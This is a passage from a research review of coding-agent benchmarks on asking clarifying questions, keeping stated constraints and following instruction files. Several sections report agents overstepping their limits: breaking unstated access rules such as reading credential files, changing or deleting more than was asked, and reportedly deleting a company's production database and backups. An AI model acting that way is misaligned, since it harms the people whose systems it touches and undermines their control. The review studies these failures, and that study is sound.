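Newer models gain a lot from asking questions when the request is plainly incomplete. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) used 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent first interviewed a simulated client who knew the complete requirements, and a separate model checked every reply for accuracy before the agent saw it. The agent then built the software without further help, and a task counted as solved only if the result passed every acceptance test.

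Nine frontier models scored between 39% (GLM-5.3 Flash) and 67% (GPT-6 Astra). Claude Opus 5 reached 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 60%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. For two of the nine, the researchers also measured what happened without the interview and with the complete requirements supplied at the start:

| Model | Incomplete request, no questions | After asking the client | Complete requirements |
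|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The interview closed 62% of the gap for Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Some of the remaining gap is due to information the agents never asked for, and some to their failure to use what they were told. After the interview, Li and colleagues quizzed each agent on the requirements in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the quiz couldn't give the builder hints. The agents got 3–6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained plainly wrong. For 6–8% of all requirements, the agent described the requirement correctly but wrote code that failed its test.

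As in the 74% result, the agents had been told to ask. Their instructions required them to clarify critical details such as inputs and outputs, so the study provides little evidence about whether they would have noticed the gaps unprompted.

### Missing requirements and missing constraints

These experiments mostly concern missing functional requirements, meaning what the software should do, and they score the finished code only on task success. Li and colleagues fixed how a program must be called and what it must return, but deliberately left its internal construction free, so an agent that read `_entries` would have lost no marks. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) comes closer because its agents build whole repositories, where a missing requirement can affect the architecture and public interfaces. It notes that earlier work on clarification mostly dealt with single functions or fixes to existing code.

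Some methods for choosing questions would screen out questions about project constraints. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a technique that generates programs under different possible answers to a question and compares their behaviour to judge whether the question is necessary. This is a sensible way to spare the user trivial questions. But reading `_entries` and calling a public method give the same output, so such a filter would discard the question the maintainers most wanted to hear.

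*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of the two kinds of gap. It removes either the goal, the context (for example, which data source to use) or the constraints from 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or producing a report from access logs. It tests five models (two versions of DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses, with 2,880 runs for each condition.

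| What was missing | Runs in which the agent asked | Runs that completed the task | Runs that broke no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not reported | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| The goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| The constraints | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

An agent gets stuck when the goal is missing, and about a third of the time it asks, but it can finish just as easily without the constraints, so it has no reason to stop. In the study by Yang and colleagues, agents mostly did not open contribution policies, probably for the same reason. Huang and colleagues estimate that fully answering the few questions agents did ask would have raised the share of runs that broke no constraint only from 4.7% to 9.4%.

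When the request stated the constraints, the same agents kept them in nearly every run, so almost all the violations in this benchmark came from missing information. This result doesn't necessarily carry over to code conventions, because the constraints were access and permission rules, such as not reading a file of credentials, and the researchers had supplied tools that reached the forbidden material. An agent that broke 95% of unstated rules here would presumably break fewer where such tools are less common. The test conditions less easily explain why agents asked about a missing goal six times as often as about a missing constraint, since the models and harnesses were the same in both cases.

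### When nothing signals a gap

In the experiments so far, an attentive reader might at least have noticed that information was missing. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, study what they call tacit knowledge, meaning the business rules, agreements about how modules interact, and working conventions that developers learn by working on a project and never write down.

One of their tasks was to write a function that sets up a search engine over documents, which a language model then uses to answer questions. The agent had the source code of everything the function depended on, along with summaries of it. Its code followed the patterns it had seen, ran without error and failed every test, because it broke two unwritten rules:

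- The project inserts each user query into a fixed template before converting it to the numbers used for matching. The documents need the same template, or the two won't match well. The agent converted the documents without it.
- Other parts of the program look up the language model in a shared registry. The agent passed the model to the search engine directly and never registered it, so those parts silently fell back on a default model.

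The agent submitted its work with full confidence and never looked for either rule. Jiang and colleagues found no sign in its reasoning that it suspected it was missing information, so prompting it to "ask if anything is unclear" would not have helped.

Both rules had left traces in the code, however. An engineer who read the code that handles queries would have seen the template and might have wondered whether documents needed it too. "Tacit" here means that nobody had stated the rule and the agent had no reason to look for it, not that it was impossible to work out.

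PRAXIS, the method that the researchers propose, therefore doesn't depend on the agent noticing anything. It works in four steps:

1. The agent practises on the project. The system blanks out the body of an existing function, has the agent rewrite it, and runs the old and new versions on the same inputs. Where the outputs differ, the agent sees the difference and tries again, up to three times.
2. The agent turns what it got wrong into short notes. Each note records when it applies, what the rule is, what the evidence is and how reliable it seems.
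3. The system attaches each note to the function it concerns, and passes it along to functions that call or depend on that one if the note is relevant there.
4. During a real task, the system adds the relevant notes to the tool output whenever the agent opens or edits the code in question.

On KoCo-Bench, a benchmark of specialised projects, an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 in the OpenHands harness solved 19.1% of tasks without PRAXIS and 32.1% with it. The best rival system solved 27.5%. The benefit depended heavily on the model. PRAXIS raised the score from 16.0% to 42.8% with GPT-5.5, but only from 26.0% to 27.5% with Qwen3.6-Plus. Newer models have since overtaken all three. The practice step mattered most. When the researchers took the notes straight from the source code instead, the score with DeepSeek fell to 27.5%.

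The practice step also limits what PRAXIS can find. It learns chiefly from differences in output, and breaking the rule about `_entries` causes none. Two engineers sorted a sample of 75 notes and found that about a third were business rules, while most of the rest concerned how to call other code or handle errors. Only 4% were matters of style that don't affect behaviour. A few notes may still record rules like the one about `_entries`, because the agent sees the original code when it can't fix a function itself. But the study reports only task success, not whether the notes made agents keep more constraints of this kind.

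People who build coding agents report that unrecorded knowledge is a common problem. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of them in 12 organisations between February and May 2026 and surveyed 80 more. Interviewees said that design reasons, historical constraints and project conventions often existed only in developers' heads. One said that searching the repository better could not help: "I have to ask the developer why it was written this way". Loading more of the repository into the context could make matters worse by hiding what was important.

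In the survey, 83.5% of respondents rated it effective for agents to pause for a human rather than guess when information is missing. This is the opinion of people who build these tools, not a measured effect, and large technology companies were heavily represented among the interviewees. The advice also assumes that the agent notices the missing information, and the agent in the search-engine task would have continued without noticing.

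### The cost of a question and the cost of a guess

Asking makes sense when the probability of guessing wrong, multiplied by the time needed to fix a wrong guess, exceeds the time the question takes. If a question about `_entries` takes two minutes of the developer's time and fixing the shortcut after code review takes twenty, the agent should ask when it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If nobody catches the shortcut until a customer receives an empty statement a year later, and the repair takes an eight-hour day, the threshold drops to about 0.4%.

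Agents don't seem to make this adjustment. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents in Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode vague instructions for operational work such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. In 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed something it shouldn't have or did more than the task required. The agents were barely less likely to act when the wording placed the action on a shared or production system, where a mistake could be irreversible. The researchers cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which supplied software to car-rental businesses, where an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups.

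Asking too many questions is also a problem, particularly when a developer has left the agent to run for hours and a question stops it. Trinh and colleagues therefore use a score that combines the share of gaps an agent's questions uncover with the share of its questions that concern a real gap. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking fifty questions scores only 14.5 out of 100. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with rewards for useful questions and small penalties for useless ones. It improved on both measures, and a model trained only on database tasks also got better at software tasks. The harness also affects how often agents ask. In the runs by Huang and colleagues, agents in one harness, NullClaw, asked questions in 26.6% of underspecified runs on average, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three.

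When an agent asks questions matters as much as how many it asks. Asking everything at the start spares the developer later interruptions, but the agent may not yet know enough to ask. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Opus 4.6's questions uncovered 11% of the gaps when it saw only the task description and 61% when it could explore the database. The Claude Sonnet models in *Ambig-SWE* read the code first, asked only for what they couldn't find there, and got about as much information as Qwen 3 Coder with a third fewer questions. For the monthly statement, the best time to ask would be after the agent has opened `account.py` and before it writes anything.

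But the agent would still have to notice that information is missing before it could ask. The evidence suggests that it usually won't notice a missing project constraint, so a developer who knows the constraint does better to write it down than to wait for the agent to ask.

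## How often do agents keep constraints they have been given?

If an agent breaks a constraint that the developer wrote into the request, a missing file or an unasked question can't be the reason, because the agent had the constraint in context from the first step. Two large studies from late 2026 measured how often agents keep constraints they have been given. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) put constraints into the request and recorded everything the agents did. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) took rules from real instruction files and checked whether agents' commits in public projects followed them.

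### Eight constraints in one request

The ANCHOR benchmark has 358 tasks based on GitHub issues from 23 repositories, covering eight groups of programming languages. The researchers collected instructions and review comments that developers had given to coding agents, and sorted the constraints in them into 78 kinds. A language model then picked the kinds that suited each task and wrote specific versions of them, such as a limit on the number of files to change or a requirement to reproduce the bug before fixing it.

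This produced 2,836 constraints, or about 7.9 per task. Another 600 checks covered the relations between constraints, for example whether the agent did two things in the required order or favoured the more important of two conflicting constraints.

The researchers judged the record of each agent's commands and edits as well as the final code change, because the code alone can't show whether an agent reproduced a bug before fixing it. Simple programs checked things like file paths and imports, and a language model judged the rest. On a sample of 480 items, the model agreed with experienced engineers 89.4% of the time. Where they disagreed, the model was usually more lenient. For instance, it might accept a final report that listed the changed files but left out the commands run.

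Some of the generated constraints might have been impossible to keep. Five engineers reviewed the constraints in 50 tasks and judged 94% feasible and 96% realistic, so impossible constraints could explain up to about six of the 30 percentage points that the best system lost.

The researchers tested ten models in two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and Cline, for 19 combinations in total. These are seven of them:

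| Model and harness | Task success | Constraints kept | Tasks with every check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Cline | 43.6% | 70.1% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenCode | 37.4% | 68.9% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4, Cline | 36.9% | 64.3% | 12.0% |
| GLM-5.1, Cline | 33.8% | 61.2% | 7.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, Cline | 31.0% | 59.4% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenCode | 23.2% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, Cline | 22.3% | 32.4% | 4.1% |

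Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the levels are probably out of date. The last column is also slightly too harsh, because a task counts as a failure even when two constraints conflict and the agent rightly breaks the less important one.

Adding the constraints barely affected task success. The success rate rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points across the 14 combinations in Zhu, Lei and colleagues' main set, and fell from 45.3% to 43.6% for Opus 4.8. Opus solved 43.6% of the tasks but passed every check in only 19.0%, so in at least 24.6% of tasks it produced working code that failed one or more checks.

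Working code was also poor evidence that the agent had followed instructions. GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode passed every check in 11.9% of the tasks it solved and 12.5% of the tasks it didn't. Models that did better on one measure did tend to do better on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across all 19 combinations. So a team that picks a model for its task success will probably also get one that keeps more constraints, but a passing test suite doesn't show whether the agent kept them on a particular task.

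### Broken constraints probably cluster

If Opus 4.8 kept each constraint with a probability of 70.1%, independently of the others, its chance of keeping all 7.9 constraints in a task would be 0.701 to the power of 7.9, or about 6%. Including the relation checks gives 9.6 checks per task at 69.0% each, which lowers the chance to about 3%. Opus actually passed everything in 19.0% of tasks.

Part of the difference may arise because some tasks have more constraints than others. If half the tasks had four constraints and half had twelve, an agent whose failures were independent would keep every constraint in 24% of the short tasks and 1.4% of the long ones. The average is about 13%, twice the original estimate, even though the average number of constraints has hardly changed.

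This can't easily explain the result for GPT-5.4-Mini in Cline. It kept only 32.4% of constraints, so if failures were independent, it should have kept all 7.9 in about one task in 7,000. Allowing for the split into short and long tasks would raise that only to about one in 180. But it passed every check in 4.1% of tasks, or about one in 24. Failures therefore probably cluster, with an agent keeping nearly everything in some tasks and breaking several constraints in others. Some tasks may have easier constraints, or the agent may lose track of the whole list in some runs. The published totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

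Opus broke about 2.4 constraints per task on average, and about three in the tasks where it failed at least one check, so a code reviewer who finds one broken constraint should look for others.

### Agents keep limits better than they perform extra steps

Compliance depended heavily on the kind of constraint. These are averages over the main set of 14 combinations, which does not include Opus 4.8:

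| Kind of constraint | Example | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies and build | Add no third-party packages | 72.4% |
| Security and dangerous operations | Don't run `rm -rf` | 68.7% |
| Scope of the change | Edit at most three files | 66.6% |
| Code style | Annotate return types | 65.7% |
| Implementation | Catch specific exceptions | 63.9% |
| Environment | Stay compatible with Python 3.10 | 63.2% |
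| Testing | Add a regression test | 56.6% |
| Use of tools | Run `pytest` with a time limit | 55.7% |
| Workflow | Reproduce the bug first | 50.1% |
| Reporting | Cite the changed lines | 41.0% |

The top three kinds consist largely of prohibitions and limits, and an agent can keep many of those by doing less. The bottom four mostly demand an extra step that the requested behaviour doesn't need. Agents had particular trouble with sequence, passing 46.7% of those checks, compared with 58.1% of the checks that two constraints held together. However, the language model's judgments were least reliable on sequence. The ranking of the top two rows is also uncertain because each rests on only 49 constraints.

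The same distinction helps to explain why agents in Huang and colleagues' AM-Bench kept stated access and permission rules in nearly every run.

A rule to use only the public methods of `Account` limits the implementation, so the nearest figures in the table are 64–67%. Those figures may be too optimistic for the monthly statement, because the agent can't comply there by doing less. It would have to add a method to `Account`.

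The harness also affected how many constraints agents kept, but which harness did better depended on the model. GPT-5.4-Mini kept 60.1% of constraints in OpenCode and 32.4% in Cline, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2 kept more in Cline (51.2%) than in OpenCode (40.7%). GPT-5.3-Codex had almost the same task success in both, yet kept 68.9% of constraints in OpenCode and 64.1% in Cline. The requests were identical, so the differences must come from the harnesses' own prompts, tools and ways of working, or from chance variation between runs. The study does not cover Claude Code or Codex CLI, and its figures may not apply to them.

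Zhu, Lei and colleagues also ran the tasks without the constraints, but they report only task success for those runs, so it is unclear how many of the constraints the agents would have kept anyway. An agent fixing a small bug, for example, seldom adds a package even if nobody forbids it. The Flask experiments by Zhu, Xu and colleagues did compare compliance with and without a written rule. The rule accounted for nearly all of the compliance, but those agents had only one rule to follow.

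### How the failures looked afterwards

Zhu, Lei and colleagues had a language model sort 20,726 failures from the main set by probable cause:

| Label | Share of failures | What the label means |
|---|---|---|
| Not perceived | 38.2% | The agent showed no sign of trying to comply |
| Traded away | 21.9% | It understood the constraint but put another goal first |
| Partly met | 14.5% | It complied in some places or respects only |
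| Misunderstood | 13.3% | It tried to comply with a wrong reading |
| Harness interference | 6.9% | For example, the harness had cut the text from the context |
| Not capable | 5.2% | It tried but could not carry out the step correctly |

The model inferred these labels from the text of the constraint and the judge's explanation of the failure, without access to the agent's internal processing. An agent that registers a constraint and silently drops it leaves the same record as one that never registered it. The top two labels are therefore hard to tell apart, and their combined share of 60% is more reliable than either figure alone. The 6.9% for the harness is also hard to interpret, because if a harness's long prompt makes a constraint easier to overlook, the failure will be labelled "not perceived".

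The low share for "not capable" suggests that agents usually could have done what the constraint required. The labels also varied with the kind of constraint. Workflow and testing failures mostly counted as not perceived, while failures to respect the scope of the change mostly counted as traded away. This is plausible, since an agent can forget a step that the task doesn't need, but it tends to encounter a limit on scope when that limit blocks a working solution.

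Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProjDevBench*, found similar trade-offs when agents built whole programs from written specifications. The benchmark has 20 tasks, mainly in C++, and the agents ran GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and three open-weight models, most of which now have successors. An automated judge ran the programs, and a separate code review checked for violations that running them couldn't reveal. Some agents used forbidden standard-library headers, edited templates that the specification prohibited changing, or left out required files. Others committed their work but never pushed it to the remote repository, although submission required it.

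The researchers conclude that agents treat such requirements as less important than working code. The paper describes the violations but doesn't count each type, so we can't tell how common they are. Its scores do confirm that the best agent on one measure isn't always the best on the other. Codex with GPT-5 scored 76.7 out of 100 for execution and 82.3 in code review, while Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 63.8 and 89.3. The review score also reflects qualities such as readability, so it can't be read as a compliance rate.

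### Rules from instruction files in real commits

Rules in an instruction file are harder to follow than ANCHOR's constraints because they were written before the task was known and share the file with many other statements. Voria and colleagues collected 621 versions of such files from public repositories, along with 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code or OpenAI Codex made while those versions were in force. The commits come from AIDev, a dataset first published in 2025, so the models behind them are probably several generations old. The study compares agents but does not break down the results by model.

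Nobody could check thousands of different rules by hand, so the researchers automated the work:

1. A small language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions. It kept the 6,552 that stated a concrete action explicitly and would leave a visible trace in the files. "Run the linter" fails this test, because the files look the same whether or not the agent ran it.
2. For each remaining instruction, another model wrote ten checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, each pair with one commit that followed the instruction and one that broke it.
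3. The researchers accepted a script if it got at least two of the pairs right and another script agreed with it on most of the pairs that it passed. This gave them scripts for 4,123 instructions.
4. They ran each script on every commit that touched a relevant type of file. For half of the instructions no such commit existed, which left 2,053.

For each instruction, they then computed the share of relevant commits that complied. The average was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some but not all.

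This pattern is partly a result of small samples. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and 540 instructions had only one, so those 540 could only score 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% still scored 0% or 100%.

Faulty scripts could also produce the pattern, and testing more commits would not correct them. One of the researchers read 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) checked what the instruction said. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. If the instruction is to name tests after the module, "for example `test_account.py`", a script that looks for a file with exactly that name will fail nearly every commit, however well the agent follows the rule. If the sample is representative, about 590 of the 2,053 scripts were wrong in some way. Wrong scripts could therefore account for many of the 766 instructions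 that agents appeared never to follow.

Other errors made the agents look better. Most scripts (62.3%) reported compliance when a commit contained nothing relevant to check. The researchers excluded commits that touched no file of the right type, but a rule about one Python module could still count as kept when a commit changed only an unrelated Python file. But the scripts compared whole files, so they could also count an old violation against an agent that edited the file. The net effect of these errors is unknown.

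The study also has no comparison with commits made without the instruction. A rule that matches an agent's default may score 100% without having any effect, and one that goes against both the default and the surrounding code may score 0%. The split between "always" and "never" could mean that many instructions changed nothing, or that agents consistently obeyed some rules and ignored others.

For these reasons, the 59.8% is a rough estimate of how often commits matched their instruction files, and it doesn't measure how much the files influenced them. Its closeness to ANCHOR's figures doesn't confirm it, because the two studies cover different rules and average them differently. Comparisons within the study are somewhat more reliable. Instructions about implementation details scored higher (63.6%) than those about testing (49.2%), and this held at every threshold for the number of commits.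 Copilot's commits scored 66.0%, Claude Code's 52.2% and Codex's 51.2%, but this may be because Copilot's instruction files contained easier instructions.

### Leaving a public interface unchanged

Several studies bear on whether agents leave a public interface unchanged, and they mostly find that agents do. The evidence on the other rule about public interfaces is weaker.

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for changes that went beyond the task. They had agents write missing functions, move or delete files, and run existing code in 115 Python repositories. They tested three harnesses (smolagents, OpenHands and Agno) with each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B, and a fourth, Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.5. The developers have since released newer models.

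A function's signature is its name and the arguments it takes, which callers depend on. Agents changed the signature of the function they were working on in less than 5% of cases in each of the three groups of tasks, and Claude Code never did so in the writing tasks. The check covers only that one function, so an agent that changed the signature of a neighbouring function would still pass. A separate check found unrequested changes elsewhere in the file in up to 21.5% of cases in the writing tasks, but it did not show how many of those changes affected an interface.

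Agents were much less careful with the rest of the function. In the writing tasks, OpenHands with GPT-5 made unrequested changes to the function's "body" at a rate of 59.33%, the highest in the paper. The agent had written the code itself in these tasks, so the researchers compared only the docstring, the description at the top of the function. They compared whole functions in the file tasks, some of which asked the agent to move an existing function to another file. OpenHands with GPT-5 again had the highest rate, 38.0%, and Claude Code reached 30.0%.

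Agents might preserve signatures more reliably because tests call functions by name and with specific arguments. An agent that changes either will often see a test fail, while rewriting a docstring causes no test failures. "Leave the interface unchanged" is one of the few project constraints that ordinary tests help to enforce, at least for functions that the tests call.

Adding rules to the prompt helped little in this study. Do and colleagues told agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash to inspect the relevant files and stay within the task. The average rate across all types of misbehaviour went from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. When the researchers chose rules to fit the task and also supplied narrow tools, such as one that can edit only the body of a single function, the rates fell to 6.1% and 12.3%. Signature changes in smolagents fell from 1.9% to zero.

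Real pull requests give a less uniform picture. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, searched Python pull requests for edits that could break other people's code, such as removing a public function or changing its parameters. They found at least one in 3.45% of the files that agents had changed and 7.40% of those that humans had changed. The comparison varied with the type of work:

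| Type of work | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

These rates do not measure compliance, because the researchers did not know whether a project had forbidden the change. A maintainer may break an interface on purpose and announce it in the next release, which could explain why humans have the higher rate for new features. The higher rates for agents in refactoring and upkeep are more concerning, because this work is usually meant to preserve behaviour. Developers have more reason to state that an interface must stay the same when they ask an agent to tidy up a module than when they ask for a bug fix.

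ANCHOR included 127 explicit constraints on preserving interfaces, such as keeping the path and response format of a web service. It reports results by broader category, and the category containing these constraints, scope of the change, averaged 66.6%. That category also includes limits on the number of files and lines, so the figure for interfaces alone could be quite different.

### Using only the public interface of other modules

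No published study appears to have counted how often coding agents use another module's private members, as the monthly statement does when it reads `account._entries`. The closest evidence is about imports, the code that gives one file access to another.

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, went through instruction files and extracted 184 rules about which parts of a project may import which others. They then checked 7,480 later commits for new violations. They found violations in 0.29% of commits with visible traces of a coding agent and 0.16% of other commits. There were only 14 violations in total, so the difference could easily be chance.

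The low violation rates don't show that agents keep such rules 99.7% of the time when a commit could break them. Many commits to the code that a rule covers need no new import, so they can't break the rule. An import check would also miss the shortcut in the accounting package, because the report code is allowed to import `Account` and breaks the rule only when it reads `_entries` on an `Account` object.

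Ghimire and Damian also found that existing code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day they were written down, and nearly all of those 33 stayed broken. An agent given one of these rules could copy the existing code that breaks it.

The category in Voria and colleagues' study closest to rules of this kind is architecture. Average compliance was 38.2%, and the median instruction scored 0%. But the category contained only 40 instructions, its difference from other categories was not statistically significant, and the problem with faulty scripts applies here too. The result is consistent with agents neglecting architectural rules, but it is too weak to establish that they do.

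One small experiment did create a temptation like the one in the monthly statement. *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation* (2025) tested whether models would follow an instruction to keep a program's business logic separate from its database code when asked for a performance improvement that was easier to achieve by connecting the two directly. GPT-5.1 kept them separate in all five runs, Claude 4.5 broke the rule in one of five, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B broke it in four. Newer models have since replaced all three. Five runs are also too few to tell a reliable model from an unreliable one, because a model that broke the rule 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of keeping it in all five.

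## Why does an agent break a rule that is in its context?

In ANCHOR, the most common label for a broken constraint was "not perceived", but a language model assigned the labels afterwards by guessing at causes. Experiments that compare rules or conditions directly provide better evidence. The factors tested are whether the rule opposes the model's default behaviour, what kind of rule it is, where it appears, how many other rules there are, and how much the agent has done since reading it.

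### Rules that oppose default behaviour

An agent's code can comply with a rule even when the rule had no effect on the agent. Zhu, Xu and colleagues found that agents writing Python choose `project_id` over `projectId` by default, so an agent that never read a rule requiring `project_id` would still comply with it nearly every time.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to separate this kind of coincidence from compliance. It has 60 coding jobs, such as fixing a bug in a web service, each spread over several user messages. Each job comes with 25–35 rules, of which 10–27 can be scored. Twelve models did each job three times, which produced 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts on 256 different rules.

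To find the defaults, the researchers had nine models do tasks with the rule withheld, and labelled the rule when at least five of the nine behaved alike. This evidence covers 287 rules in their library of 642. Most of the other labels came from earlier annotation. They then computed two scores for each model:

```
accuracy                 = rules kept / rules judged
against-default accuracy = against-default rules kept
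                           / against-default rules judged
```

The paper calls the second score Against-Prior Accuracy, or AP-Acc. Suppose that ten rules apply to a task and five of them match what the agent would do anyway. An agent that never reads the rules gets 50% for accuracy and 0% for AP-Acc. An agent that reads them, and follows those five plus three of the five that require it to change its behaviour, gets 80% for accuracy but only 60% for AP-Acc.

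These are the results for seven of the twelve models:

| Model | Accuracy | Against-default accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 |

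Across the twelve models tested, accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, and accuracy on rules that went against a model's defaults ranged from 66.1% to 78.6%. Every model did worse on those rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

Those gaps make the effect look smaller than it is, because the overall score includes the against-default rules, which supplied 52% of its verdicts. Without them, average accuracy on the remaining rules is about 84%, compared with 72% on the against-default ones. If agents had followed both kinds of rule at the higher rate, there would have been a little over a quarter fewer failures, so defaults leave most of the failures unexplained.

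The compliance rates in Harness-IF are uncertain because GPT-5.2 acted as judge in 86.8% of the verdicts, alone or together with a program. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample of 200 again, both models gave a clear answer in 116 cases and agreed on only 62.1% of those. Judge models can also be far too generous. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which a judge model put compliance with ten simultaneous instructions at 65.7% and a program put it at 21.3%. The direction of the Harness-IF result looks more reliable, because all twelve models still did worse on against-default rules in the 5,013 verdicts that programs reached without a judge, by 13.1 points on average. This gap is larger than the one for the whole benchmark, but it shouldn't be applied there because the subset contains a different mix of rules.

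*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) provides a cleaner test because no agent would follow its rule by accident. The rule was that every new or modified function must begin with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for a code-audit system. The study ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript projects, mostly with Sonnet 4.6 and some with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, all of which now have successors. Without the rule, none of 1,669 functions had the comment. With the rule at the top of a 250-line `CLAUDE.md`, 67.7% of Sonnet's functions on the main project had it.

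So the instruction clearly overcame the default, yet Sonnet left out a one-line comment in about a third of the functions. The comment can't have been difficult to write, and a lenient or strict judge can't explain the omissions because a program did the scoring.

### Demands and prohibitions

Harness-IF's failures fell mostly on rules that demand something. Rules that require an action or set a minimum accounted for 77.1% of the 8,440 failures, rules that forbid something or set a maximum for 20.8%, and mere preferences for 2.1%. It would be easy to conclude that agents are bad at doing extra things and good at holding back. But the benchmark simply contains many more demands:

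| Kind of rule | Verdicts | Failures | Share of these rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires an action or a minimum | 27,306 | 6,507 | 23.8% |
| Forbids an action or sets a maximum | 8,443 | 1,758 | 20.8% |

Agents broke the two kinds of rule at almost the same rate, and Huang, Que and colleagues attribute the 77.1% to the number of opportunities. The figure is still useful for building a checker, because one that looks only for forbidden actions would miss most violations.

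ANCHOR found a larger difference, with agents keeping limits and prohibitions more often than they performed extra steps. Yang and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they tested contribution rules. Agents met some of the demands for disclosure and checks, but never obeyed a ban on AI contributions without help. The results could differ because an agent told to "add no packages" can usually still finish the job easily, whereas one told "do not contribute" can't do the job without breaking the rule.

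Some models may also stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that, as a conversation grew longer, three of the four models with detailed results broke formatting prohibitions more often but kept including required phrases.

What a rule is about seems to matter more than whether it requires or forbids something. In Harness-IF, agents kept 82.6% of rules that set quantities but only 70.9% of rules about the form of their output, which were the hardest group for 11 of the 12 models. The same individual rules also tended to be hard across models. On the 242 rules that all of them attempted, each model's pass rates correlated with the group average at 0.57 to 0.89. The always-or-never pattern that Voria and colleagues saw in real commits would fit this, though faulty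 checking scripts could account for part of it.

### Where the rule stands

A developer can put a rule in the system prompt, a project file such as `CLAUDE.md`, the request itself, or the description of a tool or skill (a reusable set of instructions for one kind of job). A separate part of Harness-IF put two contradictory style rules in two of these places and checked which one the agent followed. Other sessions swapped the two rules, so that neither place could win just because it held the rule that models prefer. The test used nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and four pairs of rules. Programs scored every run, and 889 of the 916 runs had a clear winner.

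System prompts, project files and user requests tied for first, with an average rank of 2.22 out of five. Tool descriptions averaged 3.78 and skill descriptions 4.56. The researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each location a strength *s* and sets the chance that location A beats location B at 1 / (1 + e^(*s*B − *s*A)). The fitted strengths were 0.65 for project files, 0.60 for user requests, 0.57 for system prompts, −0.53 for tool descriptions and −1.29 for skill descriptions. By that formula, a rule in a project file should beat a conflicting rule in a skill description about 87% of the time, one in a tool description about 76% of the time, and one in the user's request about half the time.

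The tie between the system prompt and the user is surprising, because a strict instruction hierarchy would have put the system prompt first. But the result comes from only four pairs of style rules, and only six of the nine models individually showed the full order.

Although rules in skill descriptions lose out when they conflict with other instructions, a skill description is still a reasonable place for a rule that nothing contradicts. In the main benchmark, agents followed 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions and 79.1% of the rules in project files. This comparison is rough because the two places held different rules.

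A rule's position within a file seems to matter little. McMillan moved the `// @tracked` rule from the top of a 250-line `CLAUDE.md` to the bottom in five steps, and compliance stayed between 61.8% and 67.7%, with no detectable effect. Compliance also barely changed when sessions loaded an `AGENTS.md` with a line against adding such comments inside functions (64.1% with the line, 63.7% without it). That result may not hold for two equally specific rules, because the `// @tracked` rule was specific and included a reason, whereas the opposing line was general advice on readable code.

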